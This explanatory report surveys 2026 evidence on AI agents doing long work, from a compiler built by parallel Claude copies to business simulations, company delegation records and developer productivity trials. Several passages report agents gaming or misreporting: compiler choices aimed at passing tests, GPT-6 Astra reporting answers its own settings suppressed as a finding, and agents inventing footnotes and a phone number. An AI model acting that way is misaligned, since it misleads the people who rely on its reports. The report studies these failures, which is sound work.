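A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C language. Carlini set them the goal of compiling the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

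The agents had no manager. Each one claimed a problem by writing a small file in a shared folder, worked on the problem, merged its changes with the other agents' and stopped. A script then started a new session, in which the agent had no memory of earlier work and had to learn the state of the project from notes left in previous sessions.

This worked because the agents could test almost everything they did. C compilers have large public test suites, and each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, the agents moved on to compiling real programs. Linux was harder because it is one enormous program that either starts or doesn't. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's work.

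Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His new test compiled most of Linux's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow it down by recompiling some of those files with GCC. This let different agents work on different faults. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and the agents needed a further method to find them.

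The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, as well as several databases and the game *Doom*. It has clear limits:

- Linux starts up on ordinary PC processors with a small piece of 16-bit code, which has to fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's version took more than 60, so the compiler calls GCC for that part.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with every optimization switched off.
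- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of turning code into a program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- It can't compile every project. Users complained that it failed on "hello world", the traditional first exercise for beginners, when they installed it as supplied.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability. Earlier models had done worse. Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program.

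Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He calls it a competent textbook design, like the early work of a strong team of undergraduates, and sees nothing new in it. He finds several choices that seem aimed at passing the tests rather than working in general, and expects the compiler to do poorly on code unlike the tests. He also thinks Claude learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, the project Clang belongs to, and in effect translated large parts of it. Few long jobs have such good examples to follow.

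Carlini also did important work himself. He chose some of the architecture, found the test suites, wrote the checking programs and gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code. He watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When the agents began breaking old features, he added a system that stopped them from saving such changes. He shortened the tests' output because long printouts filled the agents' working memory. He says most of his effort went into the agents' working environment, but he doesn't say how many hours it took.

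### Why the shop was harder to get right

The shop was a much simpler job than the compiler, and it also had an exact score, its bank balance. But the balance changes slowly and for many reasons, so it gives the agent little help with its next decision. An agent that underprices a cube may not find out for days, and may never connect the loss with the price. A failed compiler test shows up within minutes and points to a particular fault. An agent therefore needs quick feedback on the separate steps of a job as well as a measurable result.

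Anthropic's most useful changes to the shop supplied some of that feedback. Once the agent could see what each item cost, it could tell before a sale whether it would lose money. Seeing costs would not have revealed the problem with the onion contract, which looked profitable but was illegal. The shop's customers also tried to mislead the agent, whereas a test suite doesn't change in response to what the agent does.

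CRUX's next trial tested agents on work that is even harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded what the agents wrote as they would a submission to a leading conference.

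The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

The agents did get feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it mixed fatal objections with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether this reviewer recognizes good research, since it might have rejected anything. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold had much the same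 faults.

### Simulated businesses

Researchers can repeat a simulation with a different model, which they can't do with a month in Anthropic's office. Two simulations from 2026 each put an agent in charge of a business for a simulated year.

| | Project Vend | YC-Bench | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Office shop | Startup doing contract work | Up to four online stores |
| Runs | One shop, changed as it went | 3 for each of 12 models | 5 for each of 18 models |
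| Customers | Anthropic's employees | Clients that follow fixed rules | A formula for demand |
| Suppliers | Andon Labs, in the first phase | None | Fixed bargaining rules, put into words by an AI model |

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent $200,000, a fixed staff and a market of contracts. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients, who offer good pay and then increase the work until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own failures. It sees only the last 20 turns, so it has to write down what it learns.

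Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $1.27 million on average. GLM-5, a Chinese model, averaged $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Only five of the 12 models made a profit on average. Half of the 12 took contracts from dishonest clients more often than random choice would have. Using the notes was the best predictor of success, but in about two thirds of the runs the agent never listed a client to avoid.

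*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, August 2026) added bargaining with suppliers, using data on 6,886 products from Alibaba's shopping sites. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose own model is among those tested. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but made only a middling profit. The final bank balance alone would not have shown GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness or Claude Opus 4.7's strengths. The researchers also used the repeated runs to look for learning over the year. Across 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices with time.

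The fixed rules are meant to make such comparisons fair. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' earlier simulation, an AI model plays the suppliers, so an agent may do well because it met a generous supplier or persuaded one to offer better terms. In E-Commerce Bench, a formula sets every price and concession, and the AI model only writes the supplier's messages. Results still vary between runs because the agents don't always act the same way, but luck with the market no longer adds to that variation.

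Replacing customers with a demand formula makes the simulations repeatable, but it also removes much of what went wrong in the real shop, where people asked for discounts out of mischief, invented an election for chief executive and proposed an illegal contract. The simulations do include dishonesty, but only the kinds their designers thought of. A high simulated profit is therefore reasonable evidence that an agent can plan, keep records and manage cash, but weak evidence that it could deal with the public. The real shop exposed the difficulty of dealing with the public, but it can't show which of two models would do it better.

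### How far to trust a single trial

Kapoor and colleagues accept that one or two runs aren't enough to rank agents, because an agent may do better or worse by chance. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that can do a job only 10% of the time may still succeed on its first attempt. They recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget when researchers can afford repeated attempts. But they argue that even a rare success is useful as an early warning.

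That defense is weaker if the public hears only about successes. If ten teams each try a job at which agents succeed 10% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. Companies also choose which jobs to attempt, and they may prefer those that suit their models. Kapoor and colleagues recommend six practices, including trial runs, live monitoring and full reports of cost, but not announcing a job before attempting it. CRUX does intend to publish its own plans. For the research trial, Kirgis and colleagues also collected predictions from 12 collaborators before showing them any results, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. Nine of the 11 who answered one question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

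The trials also lack a human baseline. Nobody asked a person to run the same shop for the same mischievous customers, or a team of engineers to write the same compiler. Carlini says that $20,000 is a fraction of what the work would have cost him, which is plausible but is his own estimate. The research trial comes closest, because the researchers who graded the AI's papers had answered the same questions themselves. But they had spent months on those questions, which made the comparison unequal, and their grading wasn't blind, because they knew an AI had written the papers.

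Human help is the hardest thing to account for. Even a full record of interventions depends on judgement, as Kapoor and colleagues admit about their decision to count the OpenClaw crash as a software fault. Such a record also omits help people gave before the agent started. In another trial they describe, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to recreate 94% of Next.js, a popular web framework, for about $1,100. Critics replied that much of the achievement depended on tests and software that people had already written. Anthropic says its shop agents needed a great deal of human support, both to move goods and to get out of trouble with customers, but doesn't say how many hours this took. If the shop had been charged for those hours, it might not have made a profit in the weeks when it reported one.

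Kapoor and colleagues' main safeguard is to publish the logs, so that other people can check the account and ask new questions. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for reading long logs, examines where the agent in one CRUX research run used its computing power and how its helper agents worked together. Reviewers can still miss problems, because the log of one long job can run to hundreds of millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. The CRUX team itself found the invented phone number only in a later review, after the agent had sent it to Apple.

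## Work that AI companies and researchers hand to their own agents

A single trial can show how an agent fails, but not how often. AI companies have better evidence of the failure rate because their researchers give agents work all day. These researchers need the work done and don't have to write their requests so that a program can score the results. But the companies decide what to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the jobs.

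### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers the coding agents that the company's research staff use. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

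The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains the basic method. The tasks are whatever researchers requested. An AI agent classifies the outcomes, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. A "researcher" is anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports may not match.

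In September, OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine. This makes the classifier less likely to approve bad work, a mistake the Remote Labor Index's AI judge made, but it could distort the success rate. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed on 32 of the other 70. The reported rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Benchmarks also tend to leave out research with unclear results.

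OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded, so a standard of success without help would exclude most of those tasks.

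The November results also differ greatly between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second result a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because the 75% includes any code that agents finished with a researcher's help. Difficulty of checking probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since engineers can test serving code. The two kinds of work may also differ in length.

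OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March can't be attributed to better agents alone. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 50% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on experimental ones. If researchers delegate only routine tasks in March but an equal mix in October, the overall rate stays at 50%, even though the agents have improved at both. The overall rate could also rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn which requests tend to fail and stop making them.

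Some evidence suggests that people are delegating harder work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, partly accounts for this shift, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March.

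Researchers value the agents despite the failures. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices. One team stopped holding sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments after attendance fell. But high-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, so people were still deciding what to work on.

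### Epoch AI tests agents on its own work

Epoch AI tried handing some of its work to AI agents in February, October and November 2026. Its staff judged the results by the standards they use for each other's work, and Epoch published examples of what went wrong.

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* tested agents on three jobs that researcher Anson Ho chose because they seemed hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and the agents failed all three.

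The first job was to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 settings. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and the site had no way to compare scenarios. The second job was to write an article from supplied survey results. Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs and omitted some of the survey questions. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds, much as colleagues would on his own drafts, and still preferred to start from scratch.

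The last job, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and its Substack newsletter. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho guessed that AI would have an even chance of building the website by late 2027, doing the copying by mid-2028 and writing the article by late 2028 or early 2029. He finds writing the article easier than building the website, but expects AI companies to improve AI's writing more slowly because it earns them less and good writing is hard to measure.

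In the October test reported in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models a wider set of regular tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff scored each result against a rubric of what they would expect from a colleague, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could safely leave the task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, both averaging 65%.

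Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of these results if a person had submitted them. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. If a task had ten independent requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten in 1.3% of attempts. It would have to meet each one about 93% of the time to meet all ten in half of its attempts.

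In a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a major finding about what those models could do. An automatic check for a completed experiment and a written conclusion might have passed this work. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's charts to learn from, but produced a cluttered graphic where a designer had drawn a simple one. In general, the models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples.

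In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. This is good evidence that a model that leads the benchmarks can't necessarily take over an analyst's tasks yet.

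The test is weaker evidence about how much of Epoch AI's work the models can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them. It had already removed basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and which Epoch AI now partly automates. The remaining tasks are therefore harder than Epoch AI's work as a whole, so the models could keep failing the test while taking over more of the staff's work.

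Fable 5.2 fell short on Epoch AI's tasks but produced acceptable work on 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. One likely reason for the difference is that a freelance client needs one good deliverable, while an employer who hands over a recurring task needs good results most of the time. The freelance projects also came with all the necessary files, whereas models had to find some of the context for Epoch AI's tasks themselves.

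### Are the time horizons 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company records to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that build on it, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He compares benchmark-based horizons with OpenAI's November data and similar figures from Google's model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

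The benchmark-based figures aren't METR's own measurements. They are estimates of what METR would find, based on each model's ECI score. Naam compares the internal figures with two such estimates, one for the models the companies were using and one for the most capable models on 1 September. The second estimate is 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives the internal horizons, and the other estimates follow if Naam used the same internal horizons throughout:

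| At 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal horizon | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Benchmark-based estimate for matching models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Ratio | 33 | 41 |
| Benchmark-based estimate for the best models on 1 September | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Ratio | 133 | 177 |

The smaller ratios are the fairer comparison because the larger ones may compare one company's agents with another company's model. The smaller ratios also fit METR's measurements better. In its November update, METR put the longest 50% horizon of any public model at 27 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies an 80% horizon of about 4.5 to 7 hours. The estimates of 6.6 and 6.2 hours are within that range, but 26.7 hours is far above it.

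At 50% success, the gap is still large but looks only about half the size of Naam's. OpenAI's October results were 46% for two- to four-hour tasks and 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the middle of those two bands, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, which is close to Naam's 12 minutes. The benchmark-based 50% horizon for OpenAI's models would be about 26 to 40 hours, or 12 to 18 times as long.

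The choice of success rate also affects his claim that the gap is growing. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes, so it doubled roughly every five months between March and October. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is not much faster. But the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. A curve through two points gives a crude estimate, especially at 80%, which is far from either of OpenAI's results. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's agents are progressing to longer tasks at a good rate but becoming reliable much more slowly.

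### Objections to Naam's comparison

One of the three objections Naam discusses in an addendum is that ECI may not be the best basis for the estimates. This is a serious problem for the ratios of 133 and 177, but METR's direct measurements support the estimates behind the ratios of 33 and 41.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain why the estimate for the best models is so much longer than the others, but not why OpenAI's and Google's agents do so much worse at work than their own benchmark scores imply. Naam urges Anthropic to publish similar records, which could help settle the matter.

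The third objection is that researchers also give agents impossible tasks, including ideas that don't work and questions that the data can't answer. METR's tasks can be done, since it bases nearly all their lengths on the times of people who succeeded. Even a few impossible requests would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 19% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete almost 99% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The 80% horizon is then about 32 times shorter, assuming the typical slope on METR's tasks, and that is nearly as large as Naam's ratio for OpenAI. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length.

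Impossible tasks explain OpenAI's other results less well. With the same slope, an agent with an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours should complete about 89% of tasks that take a person around three hours. If 19% of requests were impossible, it would complete 72%. OpenAI's agents completed 46%. Either many more requests are impossible or something else is also lowering the rate.

The internal and benchmark figures also count different things:

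| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's internal records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, the same for every model | Whatever researchers delegate that month |
| Human time | Mostly measured, with skilled newcomers to the work | Estimated |
| Instructions | Complete | As the researcher wrote them |
| Success | A program checks the result | A classifier finds success, and nobody intervened |

The difference in whose time is counted could matter most, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same software. OpenAI's September report says only that its estimates are for "a human". If that means an OpenAI researcher who knows the code, a three-hour task in its records might count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. This could explain most of the gap at 50% success, but it explains none of the gap if the estimates are for a newcomer.

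Interventions by researchers lower OpenAI's figures further. A researcher may step in because the agent made a mistake, but also because the request was vague or she changed her mind. METR designs its tasks so that vague requests and changes of mind don't arise.

Naam's ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, and he acknowledges that METR is trying to make its tests more realistic. His evidence is much stronger against the assumption that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can be left alone with three days of office work.

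### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

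METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports more broadly that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, which is important because improvement at those tasks may not carry over to work like Epoch AI's.

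The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

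METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would be only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. The doubling therefore has some public support, but readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

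METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Naam thinks that company records contradict such forecasts. But agents can speed up research without finishing long jobs alone. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was already getting 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and researchers could correct the agents along the way. It is less certain how long this can continue, because OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate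 to take up more of its researchers' effort and limit progress.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster the researchers must be working. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If each normally supplies half of the improvement and computing power grows no faster than usual, researchers have to find improvements three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

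Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. With the same computing, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times as much. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

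The result depends heavily on the assumed balance between labor and computing. Cotra assumes that the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so making discovery 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labor. If labor mattered more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would take only 3.7 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits her estimate, but they can't easily know how long the same work would have taken them without AI.

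## Randomised trials of software developers working with and without AI

Anthropic's staff had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, but a randomised trial can measure this. Researchers collect a list of tasks, randomly choose which ones developers may use AI for, and compare how long the tasks take with and without it. With enough tasks, the two groups of tasks will be about equally hard, so any large difference in time is probably due to the AI.

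A trial also measures something different from a benchmark of agents working alone, because a person decides whether to use AI, writes the prompts, checks the output, and repairs or discards it. An agent that fails half the time can still save that person time if its failures are obvious. The conference organiser AI Engineer reports that Joel Becker, who co-led METR's first trial, has also pointed out that speed-ups can keep growing after benchmark scores have reached their ceiling.

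### The trial of early 2025

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

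Each developer listed real issues that needed work, splitting up any that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed on each issue. Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

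Developers set the list of issues before randomisation, so they couldn't appear more productive just by splitting the work into more pieces. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without developers getting more done. Others had timed people on artificial tasks. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023), for example, found that developers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI.

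In METR's trial, issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Nobody had expected this. For an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
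| Measured | 119 |

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which issues would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. That effect is hard to notice because a developer does each issue only once, either with AI or without it, and can't compare the two times. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have led them to think they were working faster.

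The measured time included any changes that reviewers asked for, so a careless first version would have added to the developer's time. It didn't include extra work for whoever had to change the code later. Borg (2025) tested for such extra work in an experiment with 151 participants, in which some people added a feature to a web application, with or without AI, and others then extended their code without AI. The second group's work showed no significant difference between extending code written with AI and code written without it.

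### Why AI slowed these developers down

Developers could leave the AI switched off, so it should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly. Becker and colleagues therefore think excessive optimism about AI partly explains the slowdown. They examined 21 possible causes, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of issues. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. The groups were small, so the evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence for the main result.

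Developers' familiarity with the code probably also partly explains the slowdown, which was larger on the kinds of issues they knew well. One developer who was using a tool for the first time thought AI had saved three hours, while another said no agent could do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers also suggests that an AI model that matches a competent newcomer may still be slower than someone who has known the code for five years. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. They resolved 15% more issues an hour with AI, and most of the gains were among less experienced agents.

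Much of what the developers knew about their projects was not written down. One gave the example of a line that had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case, which the AI had no information about. Such gaps matter more in projects with strict standards, where agents' changes could pass the tests and still not be ready to merge. Developers also reported that AI worked poorly in projects of this size, sometimes editing code unrelated to the request.

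The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue before undoing everything and starting again by hand.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, at intervals of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI, or about 11 minutes and 5 minutes of a two-hour issue. Those 16 minutes can't explain the whole slowdown, particularly since the AI also did some of the coding. The rest includes time spent writing prompts and, more surprisingly, more time with no activity on the screen.

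The other possible causes included several that would have made the result misleading:

| Possible cause | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers did more than the issue required when they had AI | They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour, which could be chance, but those who reported doing extra work were slowed less | Unclear |
| Developers used AI too much because they were in an experiment | Some said so, but their results were not clearly different | Unclear |
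| Developers needed more practice with Cursor | No clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours | Unclear |
| People who rely on AI avoided the trial | Nobody raised this during recruitment, but one developer later said they probably wouldn't take part again | Unclear |
| Cursor was unfamiliar | Those who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower | Unlikely |
| Developers secretly used AI when it was forbidden | 3 cases in 54 recordings | Unlikely |

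Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their result to other developers, to new or small projects, or to later AI. It is good evidence that early-2025 tools slowed down this kind of expert, and that people can be badly wrong about whether a tool saves them time, but it provides very little evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### The second experiment

In August 2025 METR began a larger experiment with newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR now paid developers $50 an hour. They submitted more than 800 tasks, each again randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

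Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published the raw results in February but judged them unreliable:

| | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

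Each new result on its own is consistent with AI having made no difference. The change among the returning developers is more informative because it compares the same people, and the two intervals overlap only between 2% and 9% slower. But the pay and the tasks they chose to submit had changed along with the tools.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made this worse, because it compensated developers less for the extra time.

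Some developers didn't finish tasks they had submitted when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers abandon tasks that take a long time without AI, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

Time had also become harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. If a developer runs two agents side by side for three hours and records three hours for each task, her records show six hours of work instead of three, so work with AI looks slower than it was.

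Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Researchers can grade quality separately from speed. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), which timed developers programming industrial robots, a team lead assessed each solution and a program checked it against the company's coding standards. But the team lead knew which solutions the AI agent had helped with, which could have affected the grades.

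### How missing tasks change the result

An example shows how much the withheld tasks can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI. The other four take five hours each by hand but one hour each with AI.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 32 | 16 | −50% |
| The six, and one of the four | 17 | 13 | −24% |
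| The six only | 12 | 12 | 0% |

Suppose AI halves the time a developer's work takes, but only four of her tasks benefit. If she withholds all four from the trial, the trial will show no effect. Randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI can't correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks she submits. Adding more developers who do the same would make the wrong estimate more precise.

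This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gave some reason to doubt that. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), suggests that they have at least some idea. AI shortened the submitted tasks by 6% overall, but by 12% where developers had predicted a substantial time saving. The withheld tasks would therefore probably have raised the average time saving, though the developers' claims of tenfold savings remain untested.

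METR (2026) says its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds up these developers, but only "very weak evidence" of how much that speedup has grown since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) more strongly describes the data as a sign that newer models cause "material acceleration". Given the direction of most of the biases, it is reasonable to believe that AI was saving these developers time by late 2025, though the trial can't show whether it saved them a tenth of their time or half.

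### Estimates from transcripts

METR listed several alternatives to the old design, including shorter and better-paid experiments, questionnaires, and giving everyone the same task. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. This would prevent developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

Another option is to use the records that coding agents already produce. In February 2026 METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using Claude Code in January. For each day, the method compares the time spent working with AI with an estimate of the time needed without it. It measures the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message, with overlapping sessions counted once. For the time without AI, GPT-5 reads a summary of the session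 and estimates how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the parts that succeeded. If someone typed messages in six periods, or one hour, and GPT-5 estimated four hours of work, the time saving would be fourfold.

The seven people's averages ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the rest usually ran one. METR's first trial was poorly suited to detecting a benefit from parallel agents because it timed each issue separately.

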